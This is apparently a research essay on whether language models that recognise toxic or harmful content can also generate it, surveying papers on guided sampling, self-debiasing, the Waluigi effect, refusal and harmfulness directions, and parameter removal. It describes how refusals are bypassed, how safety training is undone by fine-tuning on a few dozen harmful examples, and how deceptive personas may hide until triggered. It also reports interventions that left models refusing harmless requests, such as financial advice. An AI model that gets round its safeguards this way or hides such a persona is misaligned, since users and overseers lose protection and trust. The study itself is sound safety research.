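Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They wanted toxic stories from a small model trained on simple children's stories, and counted a story as toxic if a classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Drawing stories and keeping those that qualified could take hundreds of thousands of samples. When they also trained a guide to estimate how likely each unfinished story was to end up toxic, they needed orders of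 magnitude fewer. However, because the classifier defined success, its false positives counted as toxic stories, and there could be many of them when toxic stories were so rare.

A low base rate can therefore be overcome, but doing so took extra training as well as a recogniser. The guide could help because an unfinished story already contains clues about how toxic the finished version will be.

Base models produce toxic text often enough that simply selecting it from their samples works. In the experiments described earlier, about 1.6% to 4% of GPT-2's samples were toxic. The rate for the best aligned models is unknown but could be far lower, since two OpenAI models wrote no hate speech in 1,836 responses each. Anyone who wanted toxic text would find it easier to combine a recogniser with a base model than with an aligned one, and the ability to generate the text would then come from the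 base model.

### Critics who cannot write

A critic can often spot a good poem without being able to write one. Computer science has a similar gap between recognition and generation in the unsolved question of whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers think the answer is no. Scott Aaronson's *Reasons to believe* gives an intuition for this: if P equaled NP, "Everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart".

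*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the point to language models, using the example of documents that state a very large number and its prime factors. Such a document is easy to check by multiplying the factors, and easy to write if one picks the factors first. But a language model writes from left to right. Given the number as a prompt, the model would have to find the factors, and no one knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

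*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the more general point that predicting the next token can be easy even when conditioning exactly on a property of the whole text is hard. The identity always defines a generator, but that generator may be inefficient.

In defence of premise 4, a language model already writes fluently, which a critic may not. A critic who could write and read ten thousand mediocre poems might well find a good one, and a model can search for toxic text in the same way. This kind of search suits toxicity better than factoring. An insult is usually apparent within a few words, so a recogniser can guide the writing as it proceeds, whereas the first half of a candidate factor doesn't show whether the factor is right.

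### Slurs and technical instructions

Premise 4 is most plausible for slurs, because a slur is a single word and a model that knows the word can write it. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who insults a neighbour with a slur uses the word, while a dictionary that defines the slur mentions it. The difference matters morally, but the word appears in both cases. A model that can quote a slur in a moderation report must be able to make that word probable in at least one context. Safety training can teach the model to avoid using the word, but removing its ability to write the word would also remove its ability to quote it.

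Mention can also lead to use, as when an opening quotation mark primes a model for toxic text.

Long technical instructions are very different. If a procedure has 50 details that must all be right, and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, the chance of a correct version is 1 in 2^50, or about one in a quadrillion. The recogniser is also weaker here, because a model can refuse a request for dangerous instructions by recognising the subject, without being able to tell whether any particular answer would work. Combining this recogniser with a fluent model would produce text on the subject, but the instructions could easily be wrong.

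This contrast resembles the one between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how is more than knowing facts, but Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that it is a kind of factual knowledge. Orgad and colleagues connect this debate to their finding that a model can lose much of its ability to write harmful answers and still recognise harm. When they retrained such models on harmful examples, most of the ability came back, but some answers had the structure of harmful content without any usable substance.

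Knowing that a word is a slur is almost the same as knowing how to produce it. A model can know that a technical procedure is dangerous, and why, without knowing how to carry it out. Sustained harassment of a particular person falls in between, because the words are easy to produce but choosing what will hurt that person takes some skill. Most of the toxicity in the experiments so far is closer to the slur, because it consists of short passages that a classifier flags for rude or hateful wording.

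### Refusing without recognising

Premise 1 doesn't account for models that have no need to refuse. A model that has never learned a slur cannot supply one on request, whether or not it understands why it shouldn't. A model can also decline harmful requests by recognising harmless ones. For example, a bank's chatbot could answer questions about accounts and turn away everything else, including requests for abuse, without any idea of what abuse is. Or a separate filter could recognise harm so that the model writing the text doesn't have to.

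These options have drawbacks. A general assistant can't refuse everything unfamiliar, and a model that doesn't know a slur may repeat it when a user supplies it, or translate an abusive message without noticing. A separate filter avoids both problems, but the system then contains a fluent model and a recogniser, which is all the identity requires. The practical difference is that a user can't easily use the filter to guide the writing if the developer runs it on its own servers. Premise 1 is therefore roughly true of general assistants that have to work without a filter, but not of every safe system.

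Premise 2, that recognition requires representation, is true but weaker than it sounds. A filter can store each banned word as a hash, a code that is easy to compute from the word but very hard to reverse. It recognises banned words by hashing each incoming word and looking for a match, without storing the words themselves. Someone could still recover the list by running a dictionary of 500,000 words through the filter and noting which ones it flags. The dictionary supplies the candidates and the filter selects among them, as in the identity. This would fail for a random string of 20 letters, because there are about 2 × 10^28 possible strings to try. So a representation that is good enough for recognition can be of little use for generation when candidates are hard to come up with.

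### Learning from descriptions

Premise 3 is that a model learns to represent harmful content by training on it. But people can learn what harassment is from a definition or a news report, without reading much harassment. A model might similarly learn to recognise abuse from descriptions and labelled discussion, with few examples to imitate.

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) tested how well models recognise toxicity from a description in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. They put a text in quotation marks, asked the model whether it contained, for instance, "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

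p(toxic | text) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

They did this for six attributes, including toxicity, threats and profanity, with 20,000 texts written by GPT-2 for each. The smallest version of GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model reached 87.3%. None of these models was trained for the task, although the team used 2,000 labelled examples to set the cut-off between yes and no. The test texts were those that Perspective had rated most and least likely to show each attribute, so accuracy on borderline cases would probably be lower.

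This shows that a description is enough to make a large model apply what it has learned, but not that the model could have learned it from descriptions alone. All of the models had been trained on a great deal of web text. The larger ones also did reasonably well when the question mentioned only "toxic language" without defining it, so they must have learned what the phrase means in pretraining.

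Descriptions can also teach only so much. A model that has learned what contempt is from an explanation could recognise it in words it has never seen used that way. But a model can't learn which word is a slur from a description that leaves the word out, and including the word teaches the model to write it. Premise 3, like premise 4, is therefore strongest for slurs. Experiments that filter the training data would be needed to test whether discussion can replace examples for other kinds of abuse.

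### Recognition as protection

If recognition made models dangerous in the way the argument suggests, one would want models to be worse at it. But Schick and colleagues also used recognition to make a model less toxic. Their method, self-debiasing, computes the probability of each possible next word twice: once for the original prompt, and once with a line in front stating that the text contains, for example, a threat. If a word becomes more probable with that line, the method treats it as suspect and multiplies its original probability by

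*e*^(λΔ)

where Δ is the word's original probability minus its probability with the added line, and λ sets the strength. If the line raises a word's probability from 20% to 30%, Δ is −0.1, and with λ at 10 the method multiplies the word's probability by about 0.37. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Self-debiasing reduced toxicity in the largest GPT-2 on the 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to bring out highly toxic text. By Perspective's scores, 61.1% of continuations were toxic without self-debiasing and 29.5% with it, at the strongest setting. The average over all six attributes fell from 39.4% to 17.6%. Human raters judged continuations of 100 of the prompts and also saw toxicity fall, from 39.0% to 19.7%. The model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, but the raters found its writing no less fluent.

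Self-debiasing therefore shows that recognition can protect a model without new training, but it does not show that a model can have this protection without the ability to generate toxic text. The method detects toxic words by making the model more likely to write them, so it would detect nothing in a model that could not be made more likely to do so. Here, as in GeDi, recognition is built on generation.

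The same study has some weak evidence that exposure to bad text makes self-debiasing work better. On a test of social bias, self-debiasing helped RoBERTa more than two versions of BERT, an older model. Schick and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa was better at recognising bias because it was trained on much more biased text. But RoBERTa also started out more biased, so it had more room to improve, and it was still slightly more biased than the other two afterwards.

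### What "can generate" means

Premise 5 is trivial or substantial depending on what "can" means. Language models normally give every token a probability above zero, so in the loosest sense any model can generate any text, even an insult when its training data contained none. But if a text has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1%, the probability of the whole text is 10^−200, and in practice the model will never generate it. Premise 5 is only interesting if it means that someone can get the text with a realistic amount of effort.

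The effort needed to elicit harmful output depends on a person's access to the model. Someone with the parameters can steer the model's activations or train it further, while someone who can only send messages can influence it only through the context, and the developer can block the replies. Zhao and colleagues warn that "a single sign change" could turn methods like theirs to harmful ends, but they mean users with access to the parameters. The best theoretical support for the claim that other users can elicit harmful output is Wolf and colleagues' theorem on long contexts, which applies only if some component of the model behaves badly in every context.

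The argument also holds only if a model that refuses abuse is easier to corrupt than one that never learned to produce it, and none of the five premises establishes this. If the refusing model is not easier to corrupt, its ability to refuse adds no weakness.

### The Waluigi effect

A stronger claim is that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Cleo Nardo named this the Waluigi effect in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a March 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong. Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. If the claim is right, training a model to refuse harm would preserve its ability to produce that harm and also make the harm easier to obtain.

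The essay treats a language model as a weighted mixture of characters, much like the mixture account of priming, and gives three reasons for the effect:

- Rules tend to appear near violations. If a forum bans a topic, people there have probably been discussing it.
- It takes a lot of information to specify a character, but very little more to specify the opposite character, since the traits are the same and only their signs change.
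- Stories often pair a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits.

The essay also conjectures that models tend to get stuck in the bad character. One rude reply rules out a character who is always polite, while later polite replies could still come from a rude character who is pretending. As evidence, the essay cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never became friendly again. People collected these conversations because the chatbot behaved badly, so they are weak evidence of how often it recovered. Priming could also explain why it stayed rude, since its earlier rude replies remained in the context.

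Readers soon challenged the conjecture. One gave a toy example in which a good character always writes A, and a bad character writes A or B with equal probability. If the two characters start out equally likely, every A doubles the odds of the good one. After ten As, the chance that the character is bad is 1 in 1,025. At the outset, the chance that a B will ever appear is 50%, the same as the chance that the character is bad.

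Others defended the conjecture by pointing out that a model can take only a limited amount of text into account. If its context holds only the last ten letters, the chance of the bad character never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a B will eventually appear, after roughly 2,000 more letters on average. If the bad character then writes only B, the model never switches back. This defence gets much weaker as context grows, because with 100 letters the minimum chance is about 1 in 10^30. In the discussion, Nardo agreed that the switch to the bad character is not inevitable.

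A bad character is harder to rule out if it imitates the good one perfectly until something triggers a change, because good behaviour is then no evidence against it. Nardo argues that RLHF would favour this character along with the good one, and concludes that RLHF is "irreparably inadequate" for alignment. But if both characters give the same replies in training, they earn the same rewards. By the earlier formula for the ideal result of RLHF, training would then fail to remove the deceptive character, but would not make it more likely relative to the good one. One critic similarly objected, asking what in the training process would strengthen deceptive characters in particular.

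A follow-up essay, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, argues that few traits have an exact opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist or a nihilist. The essay also argues that the effect should not hold for simple traits that the model already knows, such as kindness. The original argument was that training does the hard part of specifying a character, so that getting the opposite character only requires flipping the sign. But a base model can already write unkind text on request, so training it to be kind doesn't make unkindness easier to specify. The same applies to toxicity. In the earlier invented example, hostile forums had a prior of 2%, so specifying them took only about 5.6 bits of information (−log₂ 0.02) to begin with.

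*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves a version of the effect as a theorem. It describes a model's output as a weighted combination of components. If training raises the weight of a good component while the overall output stays very close to the original, the weight of some opposing component has to rise too. However, safety training is meant to change the output, at least on harmful requests, and where it succeeds, the theorem does not apply and no opposing component has to gain weight.

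The indirect evidence for the Waluigi effect is mixed. The conjecture by Wolf and colleagues about RLHF fits it, but the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest otherwise. If safety training made the opposite character easier to elicit, safety-trained models should turn malicious more readily than models without it, and in OpenAI's comparisons they did not.

Later work keeps the idea that models contain many characters but does not assume that each has an opposite. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes one such theory, the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, toxic characters can persist simply because the model learned to simulate them during pretraining.

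## Whether recognition and generation are separate inside models

The argument about refusal depends most on the premise that a model able to recognise harmful content is also able, or nearly able, to write it. A developer might be able to disable generation and keep recognition if the two rely on different parameters, but no one can remove one without the other if they rely on the same parameters.

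Neurologists have faced a similar question about speech. Some patients with brain damage understand speech but struggle to produce it, while others speak fluently but understand little. Either kind of patient alone would prove little, because one ability might be harder than the other and so be affected first by any damage. Finding both kinds is called a double dissociation, and it is good evidence that the abilities depend at least partly on different tissue. By the same standard, recognition and generation are separate in a language model if one kind of damage destroys generation but spares recognition, and another kind does the reverse.

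A model that recognises harmful text but cannot write it would be a counterexample to the premise. Refuting the premise does not also require a model that writes harmful text but cannot recognise it.

Recognising harm is also distinct from explaining it and from refusing. Orgad and colleagues tested all four abilities:

| Ability | What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A request, and the question of whether it is harmful | Accuracy on harmful and harmless requests |
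| Explanation | A harmful request, and an instruction to analyse why it is harmful | Another model's rating, from 1 to 5 |
| Refusal | A harmful request | Share of replies with typical refusal phrases |
| Generation | A harmful request | A classifier's rating of how willing and specific the answer is, from 0 to 1 |

### Abilities that grow together

In 2021, DeepMind published a report on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and compared it with smaller models. Recognition and generation improved together as the models grew. Larger models were better at classifying text as toxic, and their continuations followed the toxicity of the prompt more closely.

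Larger models are better at most things, so recognition and generation could both improve with model size without sharing a mechanism. Similarly, children with bigger feet tend to read better, but only because foot size and reading skill both increase with age.

Other comparisons give conflicting correlations. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025) studied more than 20 models from families such as OLMo, Llama and Mistral. They trained linear probes to predict Perspective scores from the models' activations, and used the correlation between predicted and actual scores to measure how strongly a model encodes toxicity. For prompt toxicity, this correlation reached 0.83 and peaked in the first third of the layers.

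The team compared six types of toxicity, such as profanity and threats, and found that models wrote more of the types they encoded more strongly (a correlation of up to 0.81). Across models, the relationship was reversed. Models that wrote less toxic text after toxic prompts encoded the prompt's toxicity more strongly while writing (−0.89). Instruction tuning may explain much of this reversal, because the comparison included both base and instruction-tuned models, which differ in how strongly they encode toxicity and how much of it they write.

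Waldis and colleagues also looked for a causal link by skipping layers 2 to 10, which encode toxicity strongly, one at a time in the base version of OLMo. Expected maximum toxicity rose by an average of 2.0 points out of 100, and by 6.2 points when they skipped layer 7. They conclude that information about a prompt's toxicity helps a model write less toxic text. But skipping a layer also removes everything else that layer does, so the rise could have another cause.

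Their own results on DPO also complicate this conclusion, because a model can evidently become less toxic without encoding toxicity more strongly. Models that other researchers had detoxified with DPO wrote less toxic text but encoded toxicity less strongly than before. They also encoded prompt length less strongly, so the loss was not specific to toxicity.

### Judging a request and refusing it

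Earlier studies had found that a single direction largely carries refusal in many chat models, and researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested the assumption. (They are not the team that generated toxic children's stories.)

Researchers read a model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. The second comes slightly later because chat models receive a few fixed tokens marking the end of the user's turn. Harmful requests usually lead to refusals, so to tell harmfulness and refusal apart, the researchers needed cases where the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

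The model's activations at the end of the instruction reflect whether a request is harmful, since harmful requests that the model had accepted were closer there to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to other harmless ones. The activations at the end of the prompt reflect whether the model will refuse, because accepted harmful requests were closer there to other accepted requests, and refused harmless requests were closer to other refused ones.

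Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by taking the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.1, which means the two are nearly perpendicular. However, steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone were not evidence that the directions did different things.

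The team therefore added a question to each request: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No", so that a harmful request now called for agreement rather than refusal. The team's slides give these examples:

| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
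| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the refusal direction made the model answer "No" to both requests, whereas it would have answered "Certainly" to both if that direction represented harmfulness. The harmfulness direction changed the answers as one would expect if it represented harmfulness.

One reader objected that "No" is not a refusal in this test because it answers the question, so if the refusal direction produces "No" here, it may not really represent refusal. The researchers replied that the name describes the direction's effect, which is to make the model write words that mean refusal in the context, whether "No" or an apology. They expected a mixture of both without the forced choice. They left open whether models represent declining a request as anything more than writing such words.

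If the refusal direction simply promotes "No", the model would give that answer about the cake whether or not its judgement of the cake had changed. The test is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects judgement, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not.

Models can also still recognise harm when they fail to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts that bypassed refusal weakened a model's internal refusal signal but left its harmfulness signal strong. Further training that made models accept harmful instructions also had little effect on that signal. A classifier based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of one class of disguised harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%.

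A model can therefore recognise a request as harmful and still comply. But these models could also write harmful content, so they do not show whether a model could recognise such content without being able to write it.

### Removing the parameters behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues addressed this by trying to remove generation and checking what remained. They worked mainly with three aligned models: Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each one, they disabled refusal, collected 412 harmful answers, and gave every parameter *W* a score:

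*I* = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

Here *L* is the loss on a harmful answer, −log *p*(answer | request), and ∂*L*/∂*W* is how fast the loss rises as *W* increases. Setting *W* to zero changes the loss by approximately −*I*. For example, if *W* is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the score *I* is −0.1, and removing the parameter raises the loss by about 0.1. A higher loss means the harmful answer is less probable, so a negative score marks a parameter that supports that answer.

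The team averaged the scores over the harmful answers. It then scored the parameters on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, counting a parameter as important if its score was large, whether positive or negative. Finally, it set to zero the parameters with the most negative scores on harmful answers, except those important for ordinary ones. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

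To remove refusal, the team instead used the parameters with the most positive scores, which make harmful answers less probable. The table shows the effect of each intervention. Recognition accuracy is the average of the accuracy on harmful requests and the accuracy on harmless ones.

| Parameters removed | Generation (0–1) | Refusal | Recognition | Explanation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: none | 0.55 | 85% | 98.5% | 4.6 |
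| Llama-3.1-8B: generation | 0.04 | 99% | 84% | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: refusal | 0.73 | 6% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B: none | 0.17 | 100% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B: generation | 0.00 | 100% | 89% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B: refusal | 0.78 | 4% | 81.5% | 3.7 |

The researchers had to bypass the models' refusals to measure generation and explanation, except in the rows where refusal had been removed. Without the bypass, the models with generation removed refused nearly every request for an explanation, and the Qwen model refused 91% of the recognition questions.

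Refusal and generation show a double dissociation. Removing the generation parameters almost eliminated harmful answers but not refusals, while removing the refusal parameters did the opposite. The parameter sets for the four abilities also overlapped very little, with any two sharing less than 3.3% of their combined parameters.

Removing the ability to generate harmful content weakened recognition but did not eliminate it. The Llama model still identified essentially all harmful requests, but it became overcautious and also called 32% of harmless ones harmful. Explanation suffered more in Qwen, where the rating fell by 1.1 points on a scale with a four-point range. Orgad and colleagues describe both recognition and explanation as largely intact, which fits recognition better.

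The evidence for the reverse, generation without recognition, is less clear. In Llama, the team could not remove recognition selectively. As they removed more parameters, recognition, factual knowledge and coherent writing collapsed together. In Qwen, removing certain parameters made the model answer "no" to every question about harm, including those about obviously harmful requests. But the model still explained why requests were harmful almost as well as before, with a rating of 4.5, so it may have lost the ability to say "yes" rather than the ability to recognise harm. Its average score on a set of general benchmarks, which includes a yes-or-no test, also fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

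A broader method of removing refusal deleted about 2,600 times as many parameters and reduced Qwen's recognition to 53%, about the level of guessing. The model still wrote harmful answers, with a score of 0.64. Its explanations were fluent but absurd. For example, it attributed the harm in a request about pirating software to the ambiguity of the phrase "pirate software". Generation can therefore continue when recognition is badly damaged, at least in this model.

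### How specific the effect is

The team ran several controls, because deleting almost any large set of parameters might weaken a model. Removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters, of similar size and from the same parts of the model, had essentially no effect. Removing the next-highest-scoring set reduced harmful answers, but by less than removing the highest-scoring set.

The same method does not always separate abilities. When the researchers used it to remove factual knowledge, the ability to write harmful answers declined roughly in proportion. Facts and harmful answers both depend on general language ability, but the parameters specific to harmful answers seem easier to isolate.

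Removing parameters selected using answers about one kind of harm, such as malware, also greatly reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The team had excluded any example from the selection that also involved the kind of harm it would test. The parameter sets for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with a set for trivia questions. Much of what the method removes is therefore probably a general ability to comply with harmful requests, rather than knowledge about any particular subject.

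Some of this ability remained. When the team bypassed refusal in two ways at once, the Llama model still scored 0.35 on a separate set of requests, down from 0.67, and the larger Qwen model scored 0.46. A long harmful context brought back some harmful output in Llama, scoring about 0.24 to 0.28, but barely affected the two Qwen models. In Llama, context may therefore lead to harmful output through a route that the removed parameters do not fully control.

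### Separation appears mainly after preference training

Orgad and colleagues applied their method to versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B that its developers released after each stage of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers that lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most ten percentage points. The last column shows the results when the team also disabled refusal, which it did only for the later versions.

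| Version of OLMo-3-7B | Reduction with refusal available | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | not tested |
| After further pretraining | 54.7% | not tested |
| After training on long texts | 77.6% | not tested |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

A model can score well in the middle column simply by refusing more often, so the gradual improvement there doesn't show that separation is gradual. With refusal disabled, the supervised version scored only 38.5%. The score rose sharply after DPO but changed little after reinforcement learning, which included no further training on refusal. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to refuse, while preference training made the parameters behind harmful answers easier to isolate.

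Ten percentage points is a lot for these models, since they answered only 33% to 45% of the trivia questions correctly to begin with. With a limit of five points, the reductions with refusal disabled were 38.5%, 83.1% and 72.8% for the last three versions, so the jump after DPO remains. The harmful requests came from the same collection as those used to select the parameters, so all of these reductions are probably larger than they would be on requests from a different collection.

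Other models fit the pattern. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, showed little separation with refusal disabled. The base versions of Qwen2.5 showed some separation, but they also refused some requests, which suggests their pretraining data contained examples of refusals. Larger Qwen models were more separable than smaller ones.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training causes the separation, but they note that the DPO version also had more training overall. A controlled experiment would give copies of one model equal amounts of further training, with and without safety examples.

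### Limits of the removal experiments

The removed parameters are necessary but not sufficient for much of a model's harmful output. Harmful answers also require grammar, knowledge of the subject and the ability to follow instructions, which stay in the model because ordinary answers need them too.

Removal also affects harmless requests. Llama refused 2.3% of ordinary questions about financial advice before the intervention and 70.1% afterwards. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered most of them, but apologised first in 73.0% of cases. Financial advice is close to subjects that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading, so these results suggest that the separation is less clean near the border between harmful and harmless.

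Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the model's ability to generate harmful answers. The intervention looks more like strong suppression than removal, though the team did not test whether the same examples could teach this ability to a model that had never had it.

The automatic scores may overstate the recovery. When asked for a poem about the positive side of a genocide, the original Llama model praised the genocide after fine-tuning, while the model with generation removed condemned it. Yet the classifier scored the condemnation as more harmful, at 0.47 compared with 0.36. This is only one example, but it shows how a classifier can wrongly rate an answer as harmful because of its subject.

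### Where recognition and generation happen

If recognition and generation use different parts of a model, they might be in different layers. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) studied six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and concluded that early layers process the harmfulness of a prompt, while late layers drive the harmful output.

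Their method, causal mediation analysis, starts with two nearly identical prompts, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They run the model on both, then repeat the harmful run with one component's activations replaced by those from the harmless run. The component's indirect effect is

*IE* = |*P*_harmful − *P*_harmless| − |*P*_replaced − *P*_harmless|

where each *P* is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, and the bars stand for the total difference between two such sets. A positive value means that the replacement moved the model's prediction towards the one for the harmless prompt.

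The effect was close to zero in the middle layers, positive in late layers and negative in the last layer. Most of the positive effect came from the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that contain the neurons described earlier. Little came from attention, which moves information between tokens. In the Qwen2.5-7B chat model, the effect reached about 0.15 in late MLP blocks, out of a maximum of 2.

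These results are weak evidence about generation, because the method measures only a change in the next token. In a chat model, that change could reflect a shift from refusing to complying, or just the difference in topic between bombs and books. In the one example that Ganguli and Moraffah give in detail, replacing late layers changed the most probable token from "calor" to "shelter", neither of which is a refusal or a harmful answer. Because late layers are close to the output, replacing them might have a similar effect for two harmless prompts, such as one about cakes and one about books. Comparing such pairs would show how much of the effect is specific to harm.

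Orgad and colleagues found a different layout. In each of their three models, five to seven consecutive layers around or above the middle accounted for refusal. The parameters for harmful generation were much more spread out. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing these parameters from the second half of the layers had no effect, while removing them from layers 2 to 17 worked as well as removing all of them. In the Qwen models, removing them from either half of the layers was not enough. The studies used different models and measures, but the Llama results are hard to reconcile with the claim that late layers drive harmful output in general.

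Probes detect the toxicity of prompts best in the first third of the layers, so recognition may well begin early. But later layers could still use that information for both recognition and generation.

### Recognising harm while writing it

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over the first 32 tokens of a harmful answer and used them to derive new directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some prompts had avoided refusal by lowering the model's harmfulness signal, but for most of these the signal returned once the model was writing. The refusal signal often also returned, but too late to stop the answer.

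Chua and colleagues obtained the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones. The direction could reflect the model's recognition of what it is writing, but it could also reflect the process that produces harmful text. However, it was similar to the harmfulness direction obtained from the prompts, before the model had written anything. This suggests that the same representation is active during reading and writing, but it does not show whether writing depends on that representation.

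How separate two directions look also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in some late layers. Researchers who examined only one layer could conclude that the two are almost the same or almost unrelated, depending on which layer they chose.

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a training method that ties the two together. If *p*_harm and *p*_ref measure how far the activations point along each direction, the method adds a penalty for harmful prompts of

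max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_ref)

For harmful prompts, the method applies a penalty unless both signals reach a chosen level *m*. For harmless prompts, it penalises either signal for being above zero. It applies the same penalties to answers, so that a harmfulness signal that appears late can still lead to refusal. Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests explicitly and to keep its other answers close to the original model's.

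HARC lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary supervised training on the same data lowered the rates to 15.7% and 25.7%, so the coupling probably helped, though some of the difference may come from HARC's term that preserves ordinary answers. On one test of harmless requests that sound harmful, Llama's refusal rate fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. General ability hardly changed.

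HARC worked least well against attacks that produced little harmfulness signal, because it strengthens a model's existing recognition of harm and does not supply recognition the model lacks. It makes that recognition more useful for refusal but leaves the ability to write harmful answers largely in place. Chua and colleagues found that someone with access to the parameters could undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples.

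### Does recognition suffice for generation?

The removal experiments count against the simple form of the premise, that recognition is enough for generation. After researchers removed generation, Llama and Qwen still classified 84% to 89% of requests correctly, but their harmful answers scored close to zero in the same set of tests. If recognition were enough, the models should have kept writing harmful answers whenever the researchers got past their refusals.

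The weaker claim, that recognition *nearly* suffices for generation, is harder to reject. Thirty examples restored most of the lost ability, which could mean that a model that recognises harmful text well needs little more to generate it. But these models had already learned to generate harmful text, and the intervention left almost all of their parameters unchanged. The examples may have restored access to that existing ability rather than built a new one from recognition. Distinguishing these explanations would require a model that had learned to recognise harm without ever learning to write it.

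The Bayesian argument also holds if recognition and generation are separate, because it does not require them to share parameters. But removing a model's ability to generate harmful text makes such text rarer among its samples, so searching for it takes more computation even when recognition stays accurate.

Llama's results support part of the original intuition. The team could not remove recognition from that model without destroying its general ability to use language, which writing harmful text also requires. Recognition and generation therefore probably both depend on language understanding. But this does not make one ability enough for the other, just as many people can read a language they cannot write, although both skills require knowing its words.

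### From harmful requests to toxic language

Most of this evidence concerns requests for harmful content, and only some of it applies to toxicity. The most relevant evidence involves hate speech, one of the five kinds of harm in the main tests by Orgad and colleagues. Parameters selected using answers about malware also helped models produce hate speech on request, so models seem to use some of the same parameters to comply with requests for abuse as with other harmful requests.

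Much toxic output comes from priming, though, where the prompt contains no harmful instruction for the model to recognise or refuse. Removing the parameters for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and much less than removing parameters chosen to reduce it. Compliance with harmful requests and unprompted malice therefore appear to depend on partly different parameters, and priming could depend on still others.

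Some evidence suggests that recognition and generation are more closely linked for toxicity itself. When Lee and colleagues subtracted the direction of a toxicity probe from GPT-2's activations, its text became less toxic, so a direction learned for recognition also affected generation. GPT-2 is a base model, and base models also showed less separation in the removal experiments. This result does not prove that the two abilities share parameters, because separate groups of parameters could read from and write to the same direction.

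Recognition and generation are less likely to be separate for slurs than for sustained harassment, because knowing a slur is almost enough to write it.

Researchers could directly test whether recognition and generation are separate for toxic language. They would select parameters using toxic continuations of ordinary and hostile text, rather than answers to harmful requests. After removing those parameters, they would measure how the model continues new hostile threads and how well it classifies abusive comments. If the continuations became civil while classification stayed accurate, recognition would not be enough for generation in this case too.

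## Filtering toxic text out of the training data

Filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data is one way to test the argument about refusal. If a model learns to recognise toxicity from toxic text, filtering should make it worse at recognising abuse, and perhaps worse at refusing to write it. Filtering also has an advantage over anything developers do to a finished model. If a filter caught every document that teaches a behaviour, the behaviour would be removed by definition, because the model would never have learned it.

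### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on data selected in different ways. To study toxicity, they scored the documents in C4 with Perspective, dropped those above a threshold and trained a model on the rest. They also tried an inverse filter, which dropped the least toxic documents (those scoring below 0.06).

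They measured generation with RealToxicityPrompts, as the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text and calculated its AUC, the chance that it rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one (guessing would give 50%). The table shows the average AUC across their four test sets.

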